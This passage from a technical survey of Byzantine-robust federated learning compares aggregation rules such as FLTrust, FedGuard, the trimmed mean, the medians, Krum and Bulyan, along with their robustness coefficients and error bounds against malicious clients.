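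With 12 attackers among 20 clients, this factor is 0.125 if the server discards 12 gradients and 64 if it discards 19 to be safe. They also have a guarantee for clients with different data, but it assumes that the server has the entire training dataset. That might be true when a server hands out pieces of a large job to volunteers, but it is not true in federated learning.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, ask for much less data. The server collects a small clean "root dataset", for example by paying people to label about 100 images, and uses it to judge the direction of each update. A round goes as follows:

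1. The server sends out the current model. Clients train it on their own data, and the server trains it in the same way on the root dataset, which gives the server's own update $u_0$.
2. For each client's update $u_i$, the server computes the cosine of the angle between $u_i$ and $u_0$. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.
3. The trust score $s_i$ is this cosine, or 0 if the cosine is negative.
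4. The server rescales every update to the length of $u_0$. This shrinks huge updates and also stretches short ones, which Cao and colleagues think are more likely to be honest.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and adds the result, times a learning rate, to the model:

$$u = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j} \sum_i s_i \, \frac{\|u_0\|}{\|u_i\|} \, u_i.$$

For a model with two parameters, let the server's update $u_0$ be $(1, 0)$. An honest client sends $(0.8, 0.6)$ and gets a score of 0.8. An attacker who sends $(-29, 0)$ gets a score of 0 and has no weight in the average. Another attacker sends $(30, -40)$, which the server shrinks to $(0.6, -0.8)$ and gives a score of 0.6. The weighted average is $(0.71, 0)$, so the attack cancels the honest client's second coordinate but cannot make the first negative. In general, attackers cannot reverse the average along $u_0$, because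 every update with a positive score points at least slightly in that direction. They can still push the average sideways, perpendicular to $u_0$, and a model with many parameters has many such directions.

Cao and colleagues prove that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one for any number of malicious clients. The theorem therefore has to hold when all clients are malicious, and then the root dataset is the only honest information there is. So the bound depends on the size of that dataset and not on how much the honest clients contribute. The remaining distance is proportional to

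$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(d \ln 6 + \ln(3/\delta))}{|D_0|}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $|D_0|$ the number of root examples and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. For 100 examples, a $\delta$ of 5% and the 199,210 parameters of the smallest network of McMahan and colleagues, this is about 84, and four times as many examples would only halve it. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss (roughly, a bowl with a single lowest point), which neural networks do not have, and root data from the same distribution as the clients' data.

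The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. With fewer than 100 root examples and 40% to 60% malicious clients, FLTrust trained models as accurate as those FedAvg trained without attackers. This held even when the attackers knew the method and every honest update and optimised their own updates against it. On a handwritten-digit task with 60% colluding attackers, the model's error rate was 4%, the same as FedAvg's without an attack.

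The drawback is that whether a client counts as honest depends on the server's data. Suppose the root dataset lacks some kinds of examples that certain clients have. If one of these clients honestly computes the update $(-0.6, 0.8)$ from its data, its score is 0 and the model never learns from it, while attackers who push the model further towards the root data get full weight. Cao and colleagues found the method effective as long as the root distribution did not differ too much from the overall one. They also leave $u_0$ out of the average, because including it would give a small and possibly skewed dataset a permanent score of 1. For next-word prediction, they mention that Google collects such data by having employees type on its keyboard, but employees may not type like everybody else. For hospital records, the server may not be allowed to hold any data.

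Trusted data also stop helping beyond one half if the server can't see the individual updates. Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning*, keep FLTrust's scoring but have each client split its update into coded pieces for the other clients, who compute the weighted average on the pieces. The server then repairs wrong results with an error-correcting code, which needs one extra correct result for each wrong one. Their first scheme needs

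$$n \ge 2f + (\tau + 2)(m + t - 1) + e + 1,$$

where $t$ clients may pool what they see, $e$ may drop out, $m$ is the number of parts into which each update is cut and $\tau$ is the degree of the polynomial that replaces the trust score. With 4 attackers, $t = 2$, $e = 1$, $m = 1$ and $\tau = 3$, that is exactly 20 clients. A fifth attacker would raise the requirement to 22.

### A list of models instead of one

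In the example of five clients against five, a server that returned both 1 and −29 would be certain to include the right answer. In list-decodable learning, a term borrowed from error-correcting codes, the learner likewise returns a list of candidates, at least one of which is good. The list may grow as a polynomial in $1/h$, where $h$ is the honest share. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) applied this idea to mostly corrupt data.

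*LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2025) brought this to federated learning. The server keeps a list of $q$ models. In each round, it picks one model and one client at random, and the client trains the model and sends back an update. The server adds the resulting model to the list and sends all $q + 1$ models to every client. Each honest client votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own validation data, while attackers vote as they like. The server then deletes the model with the fewest votes.

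The list needs at least $\lfloor 1/h \rfloor$ models ($1/h$ rounded down). Suppose 5 of 20 clients are honest and all vote for the same good model. The server deletes that model only if every other model also has at least 5 votes. With a list of 4, there are 4 others, which would need 20 votes in total, and the attackers have only 15. With a list of 3, 15 votes are enough for a tie, and the server might delete the good model. The required length is 2 when half of the clients are honest, 5 when a fifth are, and 20 when one in 20 is. With an honest majority it is 1, so the method returns a single model again.

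Training also slows down. A round is guaranteed to make progress only if the server picks both the best model, with probability $1/q$, and an honest client, with probability $h$. For 5 honest clients out of 20 and a list of 4, that happens in one round out of 16. Halving the honest share roughly doubles the list length and quadruples the number of rounds needed. Every client also has to download and test $q + 1$ models per round, which is a heavy load for phones with slow connections.

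Liu, Shan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the best model on the list approaches the lowest honest loss up to a remaining error. They assume strongly convex losses, data from one distribution for all clients, and a server that knows a lower bound on $h$. Honest clients must also judge models accurately. With $h = 0.25$ and a list of 4, each client's loss estimate must be close to the true loss at least about 96% of the time, because a client's vote counts only if all five of its estimates are good.

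One test of the method used 35 clients, 60% of them attackers, to train models to recognise handwritten characters from 62 classes. The best model on the final list, a small neural network, reached 71% to 73% accuracy under each of six attacks. Four other rules, including the plain mean, fell to 5% or less under most of these attacks, though one of them reached 78% when the attackers sent random noise. The server can't tell which model on the list is best, but clients can, because each can trust its own data and test the candidates on them. The symmetry therefore holds only for the server, and the method works well if the clients are the ones who will use the model. A company that wants one model for its own product still can't tell which one to choose.

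### What a defence against 90% attackers relies on

Several recent papers claim that their methods withstand attacker shares far above one half. The symmetry argument has no exceptions, so each method must use information that the argument assumes is unavailable. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports results with 90% attackers, very uneven data and seven kinds of attack at once.

Their server starts with a small clean seed dataset, which it copies many times over. Before federated training begins, it trains "shadow models" on these data, some imitating honest clients and others imitating known attacks. It then trains a classifier to recognise malicious models from the differences in how confidently the two kinds predict the seed examples. The server sends the seed data to all clients, who must include them in their training, and in each round it discards the models that the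 classifier flags. If the classifier flags all of them, the server keeps the one that deviates least from an honest reference model.

So FedGuard has trusted data, as FLTrust does, and also a catalogue of attacks. Jiang and colleagues justify the 90% figure with a finding that more than 90% of the registered accounts in some mobile systems may be compromised. A server might tackle this problem of fake identities by checking who its clients are.

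In the tests with 30 clients, 27 of them attackers, FedGuard reached 96.22% accuracy on handwritten digits when the data were evenly spread, compared with 98.56% for FedAvg without attackers. FLTrust reached 26.16%, but the server had only 0.01% of the dataset as trusted data, about 7 images, which is too few to include all ten digits. Cao and colleagues had given FLTrust close to 100 images, and the comparison does not show how it would have done here with that many. On traffic signs, a simpler rule that keeps the updates that perform best on the clean data matched FedGuard at 97.79%, though that rule was told the number of attackers.

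FedGuard's result in its most extreme test is hard to believe as described. With 7 of 8 clients attacking, it never selected an attacker in ten rounds and reached 84.82% accuracy on handwritten digits. But the images were split so unevenly that nearly all examples of a digit would normally go to a single client. The one honest client should then have had mostly one or two of the ten digits, and a model trained on its data should have failed on the rest. Seven seed images can hardly make up the difference, so either this client's data were much more varied than the split implies, or the model learned from some other source.

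Jiang and colleagues give no theorem, and their seven attacks are all of known types, none designed to deceive the classifier. Every client receives the seed images, so an attacker who knows the method can train a model that handles those images as an honest model would and misbehaves on everything else. Zeno's server avoids this by drawing its examples only after the gradients have arrived, and FLTrust's server never sends its root data to anyone.

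## What does a robust aggregation rule guarantee below half?

When fewer than half of the clients are attackers, a robust aggregation rule keeps its output near the mean of the honest vectors, though no rule can guarantee an exact match. The distance depends on the rule, the share of attackers and how much the honest vectors differ.

### One number for the worst error

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, put all of this into one inequality. They call a rule $F$ $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and for every group $S$ of $n - f$ of them,

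$$\|F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the group. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and that mean. The right side is $\kappa$ times the spread of the group, meaning the average squared distance of its members from their mean. The number $\kappa$ is the robustness coefficient, and smaller is better. If 8 honest clients send 0 and 8 send 2, their mean is 1 and their spread is 1. A rule with $\kappa = 4$ then has to return a number between −1 and 3, whatever the 4 attackers send.

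With 20 clients and 4 attackers, the rule's single output has to satisfy the inequality for all 4,845 groups of 16. This includes groups that contain attackers, because a rule that was accurate for all groups but one would have no guarantee if that group happened to be the honest one.

If 16 of the 20 vectors are identical, their spread is zero, so the rule must return their common value. The plain mean has no finite $\kappa$, since one attacker can move it by any amount while the honest spread stays the same. Unlike the $\varepsilon$ of $(f, \varepsilon)$-resilience, $\kappa$ does not depend on scale, because multiplying all vectors by 100 multiplies both sides of the inequality by 10,000.

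An earlier definition by Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, compares the error with the diameter of the honest group, the largest distance between any two of its members. A single unusual client can make the diameter large. If 15 honest clients send 0 and one sends 16, the diameter is 16, while the square root of the spread is 3.9. A bound in terms of the spread is therefore stricter.

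Allouah and colleagues also prove what $\kappa$ means for training. Suppose that honest clients send exact gradients and that the spread of these gradients never exceeds $G^2$. The server runs $T$ rounds and keeps the model from the round with the shortest aggregate. For that model $\hat{w}$,

$$\|\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat{w})\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4\beta \, (L_{\mathcal{H}}(w_0) - L^*)}{T},$$

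where $w_0$ is the starting model, $L^*$ the lowest honest loss, and $\beta$ a limit on how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The second term shrinks with more rounds and the first does not, so halving $\kappa$ halves the bound on the error that remains. If all honest clients send identical gradients, $G$ is zero and any finite $\kappa$ is good enough.

### The floor under every rule

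Suppose 16 clients send 0 and 4 send 1. If the 16 are honest, the rule has to return 0. But the honest group could also consist of 12 of the zeros and the 4 ones, with 4 attackers hiding among the zeros. That group has a mean of 0.25 and a spread of 0.1875. The output of 0 misses the mean by 0.25, and the square of that, 0.0625, is a third of the spread. So no rule can have a $\kappa$ below 1/3 with 4 attackers among 20 clients. In general, the second group has the mean $f/(n-f)$ and the spread $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$, and the same division gives

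$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n - 2f}.$$

The attackers in this argument only copy the majority. The 4 honest clients whose data differ lose their influence because the server cannot rule out that they are the attackers.

With 20 clients, the floor is 0.06 for 1 attacker, 0.33 for 4, 0.75 for 6, 2 for 8 and 4.5 for 9. With 10 attackers, the denominator is zero and no finite $\kappa$ exists, as in the example of five clients against five. When the attacker share is well below one half, the floor is roughly proportional to it. A rule whose $\kappa$ also shrinks in proportion to the share is called order-optimal, though its $\kappa$ may still be several times the floor.

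### Medians and the trimmed mean

To see how the rules differ, suppose nine honest clients send 1, while seven honest clients and four attackers send 0. The honest mean is 0.5625 and the honest spread is 0.246.

The coordinate-wise median sorts the $n$ values the clients sent for each parameter and returns the middle one (or the average of the middle two). Here it returns 0, because 11 of the 20 values are zeros. The squared error is 1.29 times the spread, so the median's $\kappa$ is at least 1.29 for these numbers.

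The geometric median handles each update as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. The distances are not squared, so each vector pulls on the point with the same strength however far away it lies, and sending an enormous vector gains an attacker nothing extra. For a model with one parameter it coincides with the ordinary median, and here it also returns 0. Allouah and colleagues prove the same upper bound for both medians, valid for any $f$ below $n/2$:

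$$\kappa = 4\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2.$$

With 20 clients and 4 attackers this is 7.1.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the other $n - 2f$. In the example it drops four zeros and four ones, and the remaining seven zeros and five ones average 0.417. The squared error is 0.09 times the spread. The rule also works for any $f$ below $n/2$, and its bound is

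$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right),$$

or 2.67 for 4 attackers among 20 clients. The main step of the proof concerns attackers whose values survive the trimming. For every such value, the server must have trimmed at least one honest value on each side, because only $f$ attackers exist and at least one of them is not among the trimmed. The surviving value therefore lies between two honest ones and cannot be further from the honest mean than both of them. The server has to know $f$ for this, and if it trims fewer values than there are attackers, the rule has no finite $\kappa$, as *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves.

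Unlike the medians, the trimmed mean is order-optimal. With a single attacker among 20 clients, its bound falls to 0.35. The median can still miss the honest mean by 0.9 times the spread, for example if 9 honest clients send 1 while the other 10 and the attacker send 0. The attacker barely matters in that case, since the median of the 19 honest values is already 0. The error comes from the difference between a median and a mean, so it remains even without attackers. Allouah and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ is at least 1/3 for both medians, however small the attacker share.

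In the example with 4 attackers, the plain mean of all 20 values is 0.45, which is closer to the honest mean than either median or the trimmed mean. Robust rules lose some accuracy in such mild cases but limit the error in bad ones.

Under the definition of Allouah and colleagues, rules that treat parameters separately do not get worse as models grow. Squared errors and squared distances both add up over the parameters, so if the inequality holds for each parameter, it holds for the whole vector with the same $\kappa$. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the same argument to show that the trimmed mean is order-optimal. But *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) compares the unsquared error with the honest spread, and there the coefficient of the coordinate-wise median gains a factor of $\sqrt{d}$,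 about 446 for a network with 199,210 parameters. The geometric median's coefficient has no such factor, so a comparison between the two medians depends on which definition one uses.

### Krum, MultiKrum and Bulyan

A different approach is to look for vectors that lie close together. The server could examine every group of $n - f$ vectors and pick the one with the smallest diameter, but for 100 clients with 20 attackers there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ groups. Blanchard and colleagues proposed a cheaper rule that needs only the distances between pairs of vectors. They named it Krum after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire. It works as follows:

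1. For each vector, the server finds the $n - f - 2$ other vectors closest to it. With 20 clients and 4 attackers, these are 14.
2. It adds up the squared distances to these neighbours, which gives the vector's score.
3. It returns the vector with the lowest score.

Leaving out the most distant vectors defeats the collusion that breaks the simpler rule of picking the vector closest to all others. In the earlier example, 16 honest clients sent 1, three attackers sent −37 and a fourth sent −5. The vector at −5 now scores 504, because its 14 nearest neighbours are all honest vectors, while each honest vector has 14 identical neighbours and scores 0.

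Blanchard and colleagues prove their guarantee for $2f + 2 < n$, which allows up to 8 attackers among 20 clients. Under this condition, at least one of the $n - f - 2$ neighbours of any vector is honest. They leave open whether the condition is necessary. Their guarantee also requires the noise in the honest gradients to be small compared with the gradient itself. Allouah and colleagues study a variant that counts one more neighbour, and they prove $\kappa = 6(n-f)/(n-2f)$ for every $f$ below $n/2$, without a condition on noise. For 4 attackers among 20 clients, $\kappa$ is 8.

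Krum returns a single client's vector and discards the rest. MultiKrum instead averages the $m$ vectors with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues proved a guarantee for a version that runs Krum $m$ times and removes the chosen vector each time, provided that $2f + 2 < n - m$ and $n$ is large enough. In the running example, this condition would allow averaging at most 9 vectors. They did not have a proof for the simpler version, which computes all scores once and averages the $m$ best vectors.

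Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supply that proof. They first point out that the definition of $(f, \kappa)$-robustness does not give a rule one particular $\kappa$. If the inequality holds for 8, it also holds for 9 and for 100, so a published value may tell more about the proof than about the rule. They therefore define the optimal coefficient as the largest ratio that any input can produce, or that inputs can come arbitrarily close to:

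$$\kappa^*(F) = \sup_{x_1, \dots, x_n, \, S} \frac{e_S^2}{V_S}.$$

Here $e_S$ is the distance between the rule's output and the mean of the group $S$, and $V_S$ is the spread of that group.

Any single example gives a lower bound on $\kappa^*$, and an upper bound needs a proof that covers all inputs. For Krum, they lower the upper bound to

$$\kappa^* \le (\sqrt{2} + 1)^2 \, \frac{n-f}{n-2f},$$

which is 7.8 in the running example. The example of 9 ones and 11 zeros is theirs, and it shows that Krum's coefficient is at least 1.29. Krum returns 0 there, just as the medians do.

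For MultiKrum with $m = n - f$, the largest number their analysis covers, the upper bound is

$$\kappa^* \le \frac{n-f}{n-2f} \left( \sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}} + \sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}} + \frac{f}{n-f} \right)^2.$$

With 20 clients and 4 attackers, the server averages 16 vectors and the bound is 4.4. Averaging only a few vectors brings no provable gain. Here the bound stays at Krum's 7.8 until the number of averaged vectors, $m$, reaches 10. (Theorem 1 of the paper has "≥" before the upper bound, but this is a misprint, since the two theorems it follows from have "≤".)

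The lower bound is $4f/(n-2f)$ when $n > 3f$, which is 1.33 here. It comes from a case where 12 honest clients send 0, 4 honest clients send −1, and the 4 attackers send 0.99. MultiKrum keeps the 12 zeros and four other vectors. The attackers' vectors are slightly closer to the zeros than the honest −1s, so it keeps all four of them and discards the honest −1s. The output is about 0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25.

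The gap between these two bounds widens when there are few attackers. For 10 attackers among 1,000 clients, MultiKrum's coefficient lies between 0.04 and 1.33. The upper bound cannot be exact in this region, because with no attackers MultiKrum averages every vector and makes no error, yet the bound is 1. Whether MultiKrum is order-optimal therefore remains open.

Distances over whole vectors can also hide a large change in one parameter. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of 199,210 parameters, the distance between them is 4.46. An attacker can copy one of these updates and change a single parameter by 4.46, and the result will be no further from the original than the other honest update is. Rules that treat parameters separately have the opposite weakness because, as *SpectralKrum* (2025) explains, an attack vector can be small in every coordinate and still be large overall.

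Bulyan combines both kinds of rule. As *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes it, the server first uses Krum to select $n - 2f - 2$ vectors one at a time. It then averages the $n - 4f - 2$ of them closest to their coordinate-wise median. In the running example of 20 clients and 4 attackers, it selects 10 vectors and averages only 2. The tenth pick is from 11 vectors, the smallest number on which Krum works with 4 attackers. Bulyan requires $n \ge 4f + 3$, because otherwise no vectors would remain to average, so the share of attackers it tolerates is slightly less than a quarter. Tolerating 5 attackers would take 23 clients.

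*SpectralKrum* describes a version that selects $n - 2f$ vectors and applies a trimmed mean to them, and adds that Bulyan inherits weaknesses from both parts. It handles heterogeneous data poorly, like Krum, and looks at each parameter in isolation, like the trimmed mean. Neither Allouah and colleagues nor Bareilles and colleagues give a $\kappa$ for it. (The 2021 paper has a constant called $\kappa$ for Bulyan, but it belongs to a condition on gradient noise and is not a robustness coefficient.)

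### Why mixing vectors first helps

Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, a step that comes before the aggregation rule. The server replaces each vector with the average of the $n - f$ vectors closest to it, including itself, and then applies a rule such as the median to the results. As with Krum, the server must compute the distance between every pair of vectors over the whole model. That is 190 distances for 20 clients and about 12.5 million for 5,000 phones.

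In the example with 9 ones and 11 zeros, each client that sent 1 gets the average of nine ones and seven zeros, 0.5625. Each client that sent 0 gets the average of eleven zeros and five ones, 0.3125. The median of the mixed values is 0.3125. Its squared error is a quarter of the honest spread, compared with 1.29 times the spread without mixing.

The proof that this works in general has three steps:

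1. Take an honest client $i$. Its $n - f$ nearest neighbours and the honest group both have $n - f$ members, out of $n$ vectors in all, so they differ in at most $f$ members. The mixed vector $y_i$ is therefore the honest mean with at most $f$ of its $n - f$ vectors exchanged. Those that came in are also close to $x_i$, because otherwise they would not be among its nearest neighbours. This limits the squared distance between $y_i$ and the honest mean to $4f/(n-f)$ times the average squared distance from $x_i$ to the honest vectors.
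2. Averaged over all honest clients, the squared distance between two honest vectors is twice the honest spread. So the mixed vectors of the honest clients lie, on average, within $8f/(n-f)$ times the original spread of the honest mean. This limit covers both how much they still differ from one another and how far their own mean has moved.
3. The aggregation rule adds an error of at most $\kappa$ times the spread of the mixed vectors. Combining it with the movement of the mean gives a new coefficient

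$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f} \, (\kappa + 1).$$

A rule such as Krum or a median, whose $\kappa$ otherwise stays at some constant as attackers become rare, thus gets a $\kappa$ that shrinks in proportion to the attacker share. The lower bound on $\kappa$ is of the same order, so no rule can do better by more than a constant factor.

However, the constant matters in small systems. With 4 attackers among 20 clients, the formula gives $2(\kappa + 1)$, which raises Krum's bound from 7.8 to 17.5. With one attacker, it lowers the bound from 6.2 to 3.0 for 20 clients and from 5.9 to 0.56 for 100. Krum's proven bound improves only if fewer than about a tenth of the clients are attackers.

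The table lists the rules and their coefficients. The last two columns are for 20 clients and 4 attackers. The lower limit is the general floor unless an example gives a higher one.

| Rule | Condition on $f$ | Most attackers among 20 | $\kappa$ at most | $\kappa$ at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $f < n/2$ | 9 | 7.1 | 1.29 |
| Geometric median | $f < n/2$ | 9 | 7.1 | 1.29 |
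| Trimmed mean | $f < n/2$ | 9 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| Krum | $2f + 2 < n$; variant: $f < n/2$ | 8; variant: 9 | 7.8 (variant) | 1.29 |
| MultiKrum, averaging $n - f$ | $f < n/2$ | 9 | 4.4 | 1.33 |
| Bulyan | $n \ge 4f + 3$ | 4 | no bound given | 0.33 |
| Mixing, then trimmed mean | $f < n/2$ | 9 | 7.3 | 0.33 |

The intervals overlap, so the proofs do not show whether the trimmed mean or MultiKrum is better in this case. Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and both medians as an open problem. Some of the existing bounds are certainly loose. With 20 clients and $f = 9$, the trimmed mean keeps only the middle two values of each parameter, which makes it the same rule as the median, but the formula for the trimmed mean gives 148.5 and the formula for the median gives 121.

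### What κ leaves out

A rule with a better coefficient does not always train a better model. Allouah and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with 17 clients, 4 of them attackers, and very uneven data. They recorded each rule's best accuracy during training under five attacks. In this setting, the trimmed mean has a better proven bound than the geometric median (3.9 against 8.3), but its accuracy under the most damaging attack was lower (27% against 58%). Mixing before the trimmed mean weakens the proven bound to about 12, but it raised that accuracy to 79%. Without attackers, the model reached 98%. They suspect that an average-case rather than worst-case analysis could explain the gain from mixing.

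An aggregation rule does not necessarily fail when the number of attackers exceeds its limit. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) makes this point about the median, which also depends on the values the attackers choose and how the honest values are distributed. If 11 of 20 clients are attackers, but 6 send a huge positive number and 5 a huge negative one, the median still lies within the range of the honest values.

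The permitted error grows with the honest spread, so a small $\kappa$ can still allow a large error. With the trimmed mean's bound of 2.67 on $\kappa$, the output may be off by up to 0.16 if the honest spread is 0.01, and by up to 16 if it is 100. If the honest gradients have a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, the same bound permits an output of −0.63, which moves the parameter in the wrong direction. With 4 attackers among 20 clients, the floor implies that no rule can exclude such a reversal once the honest spread is more than three times the square of the mean.

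Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, object that absolute measures of the distance to the average only allow an analysis of the worst input. They judge an output by what was achievable on the vectors the server received. They take the mean of every group of $n - f$ vectors, find the smallest ball containing these means, and divide the output's distance from the honest mean by the ball's radius. With 9 ones and 11 zeros, the possible means run from 0.3125 to 0.5625, so the radius is 0.125. The median's error is 4.5 times the radius and the trimmed mean's is 1.2 times.

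This measure is lenient in cases where $\kappa$ is strict. If 16 honest clients send 1 and 4 attackers send −29, the group means range from −6.5 to 1. The midpoint, −2.75, would push the model in the wrong direction, yet its ratio is exactly 1, the best that any output can guarantee when every group might be the honest one. Cambus and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can drag the midpoint arbitrarily far away, so they add a separate requirement, for example that each coordinate of the output lie within the range of the honest values. In this case, only an output of 1 meets that requirement.

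## Why can attackers do harm even when honest clients hold similar data?

The error that a robust rule allows grows with the spread of the honest vectors, and this spread is not zero even if all clients draw their data from one distribution. Each client computes its update on a random sample, so honest updates scatter around the true gradient, and attackers can send harmful vectors that fall within that scatter.

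### Krum's condition on the noise

Suppose every training example is a number $a$, which is 5 with probability 1/5 and 0 otherwise, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$. The examples have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so the best $w$ is 1. At $w = 0$ the true gradient is −1, but a client that uses one example computes either 0 or −5. With a batch of $b$ examples, the standard deviation of the client's gradient falls to $2/\sqrt{b}$.

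For a model with $d$ parameters, let $s$ be the standard deviation of each entry of a client's gradient. The noise as a whole then has a typical length of $\sigma = \sqrt{d}\,s$. Blanchard and colleagues prove Krum resilient only if this is small compared with the true gradient $g$:

$$\eta\,\sqrt{d}\,s < \|g\|, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{2(n-f) + 2f\,\frac{(f+1)(n-f-1)-1}{n-2f-2}}.$$

With 20 clients and 4 attackers, $\eta$ is 9.55, so the noise must be shorter than about a tenth of the gradient. The left side is an upper bound on the distance between Krum's average output and $g$. Once this bound exceeds the length of $g$, it no longer rules out an output that points the wrong way.

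The condition is hard to meet for large models because noise in every parameter counts. For a network with 199,210 parameters and a gradient of length 1, $s$ would have to be below 0.00023. If all entries of the gradient were about equally large, the dimension would cancel, because the gradient's length would also grow with $\sqrt{d}$. But if only some parameters have a sizeable gradient, the others add noise while adding little to the gradient's length.

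The condition also fails near convergence, because the gradient shrinks to zero and the noise does not. In the one-parameter example, a batch of 365 is enough at $w = 0$. At $w = 0.9$ the gradient is ten times smaller, so the batch has to be a hundred times larger, about 36,500. At $w = 1$ no batch is large enough. Krum may still work when the condition fails, but the proof no longer applies.

Other rules have similar conditions with different constants. *Garfield* (2020), which describes a software system for Byzantine-robust training, gives $\sqrt{n-f}$ for the coordinate-wise median, which is 4 here. For averaging the group of $n-f$ vectors with the smallest diameter, it gives $2\sqrt{2}f/(n-f)$, or 0.71, but that rule has to search all such groups. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* gives Bulyan the same constant as Krum. Farhadkhani and colleagues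 object that such conditions require the noise to vanish along with the gradient, which often doesn't happen in practice.

### Room to hide in many dimensions

A high dimension also helps an attacker directly, because rules that compare whole vectors can miss a large change in one parameter. Honest vectors typically lie $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ from each other but only about $\sigma$ from their average, so an attacker can send the average with one parameter changed by $\sigma$ without standing out. That change is 446 times that parameter's own standard deviation in the network with 199,210 parameters, and 2,225 times in the largest network of McMahan and colleagues. If all four attackers among 20 clients send the same vector, their vectors are also each other's nearest neighbours, and by the same arithmetic Krum will pick their vector for changes of up to roughly 550 standard deviations in the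 smaller network.

In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) called this room the attacker's leeway, and it grows with $\sqrt{d}$. *Cronus* (2019) describes their attack as the one above, with a single large entry and the honest average everywhere else. El Mhamdi and colleagues found the attack highly effective on two image datasets and proposed Bulyan in response. Bulyan's second stage compares the vectors one parameter at a time. They proved that this narrows the leeway to the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, though Bulyan needs larger batches.

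Aggregation rules that treat each parameter separately stop a large change to one parameter, but small errors in many parameters add up. In a model with $d = 199{,}210$ parameters, attackers who shift every entry of the aggregate by half a standard deviation move it by 223 standard deviations in total. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* compares the possible errors assuming only that the noise in any direction has a standard deviation of at most $s$. With an attacker share $\alpha = f/n$, the error can be of order $s\sqrt{\alpha d}$ for the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, but is of order $s\sqrt{\alpha}$ for the best estimators. With 20% attackers and the same model, these expressions equal about $200s$ and $0.45s$.

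This is consistent with the trimmed mean having a robustness coefficient $\kappa$ that does not depend on $d$, because the coefficient multiplies the honest spread, which is about $ds^2$. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, write that the better estimators need on the order of $d^2$ operations per round, which is 40 billion for the small network. They also doubt that a better estimate of the mean leads to better training.

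### The error that no algorithm can avoid

How much harm is unavoidable when all data come from one distribution? *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* answers this for the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones for the underlying distribution. If each of $n$ clients holds $N$ examples, every algorithm has a constant probability of an error of at least the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{nN}}.$$

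The second term is ordinary sampling error, which is present even without attackers and shrinks as the total number of examples $nN$ grows. The first term is the error the attackers add. An honest client's own estimate is off by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the attackers can shift the result by about $\alpha$ times that amount.

For one parameter and 20 clients with 100 examples each, 20% of them attackers, the two terms are 0.020 and 0.022. With 2,000 clients and the same share of attackers, the second term falls to 0.002 but the first stays at 0.020, and only more data per client would reduce both.

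The first term comes from a milder version of the symmetry between two camps of five clients. Suppose each client estimates a mean from 100 examples with a standard deviation of 1, so honest estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true mean is 0 in one case and 0.064 in another, the distributions of honest estimates in the two cases overlap by about three-quarters. Attackers who make up a fifth of the clients can then send the values that are more common in the other case, so that the server sees the same mixture in both. Its estimate must be off by at least 0.032 in one of the cases, however many clients take part.

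The lower bound holds for normally distributed data and assumes that each client is independently an attacker with probability $\alpha$. The paper also shows that gradient descent with the trimmed mean reaches the same dependence on $\alpha$, $n$ and $N$ for strongly convex losses. The median adds an error of order $1/N$, because a median differs from a mean when the noise is skewed. This error does not matter if each client has at least about as many examples as there are clients. The paper does not show that either method has the best dependence on $d$.

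Attackers can do more harm if the noise can have heavy tails. Karimireddy and colleagues show that when only the variance of the noise is bounded, the squared error can be as large as $\alpha\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ bounds the average squared distance between two honest vectors. The error is then proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$, rather than to $\alpha$ as with normally distributed noise. With 1% attackers, this factor is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

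The shape of the noise can make an aggregation rule fail even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues consider an odd number of clients whose values are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The mean is 0, but Krum and the median always return +1 or −1. In an experiment, they divided handwritten digits at random among 16 clients, each of which used a single image per round. Half of the images showed one digit, a quarter showed a second, and so on. Median-based rules discarded the rarer gradients as outliers, so they reached at most 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common digits. The trimmed mean did not have this limit.

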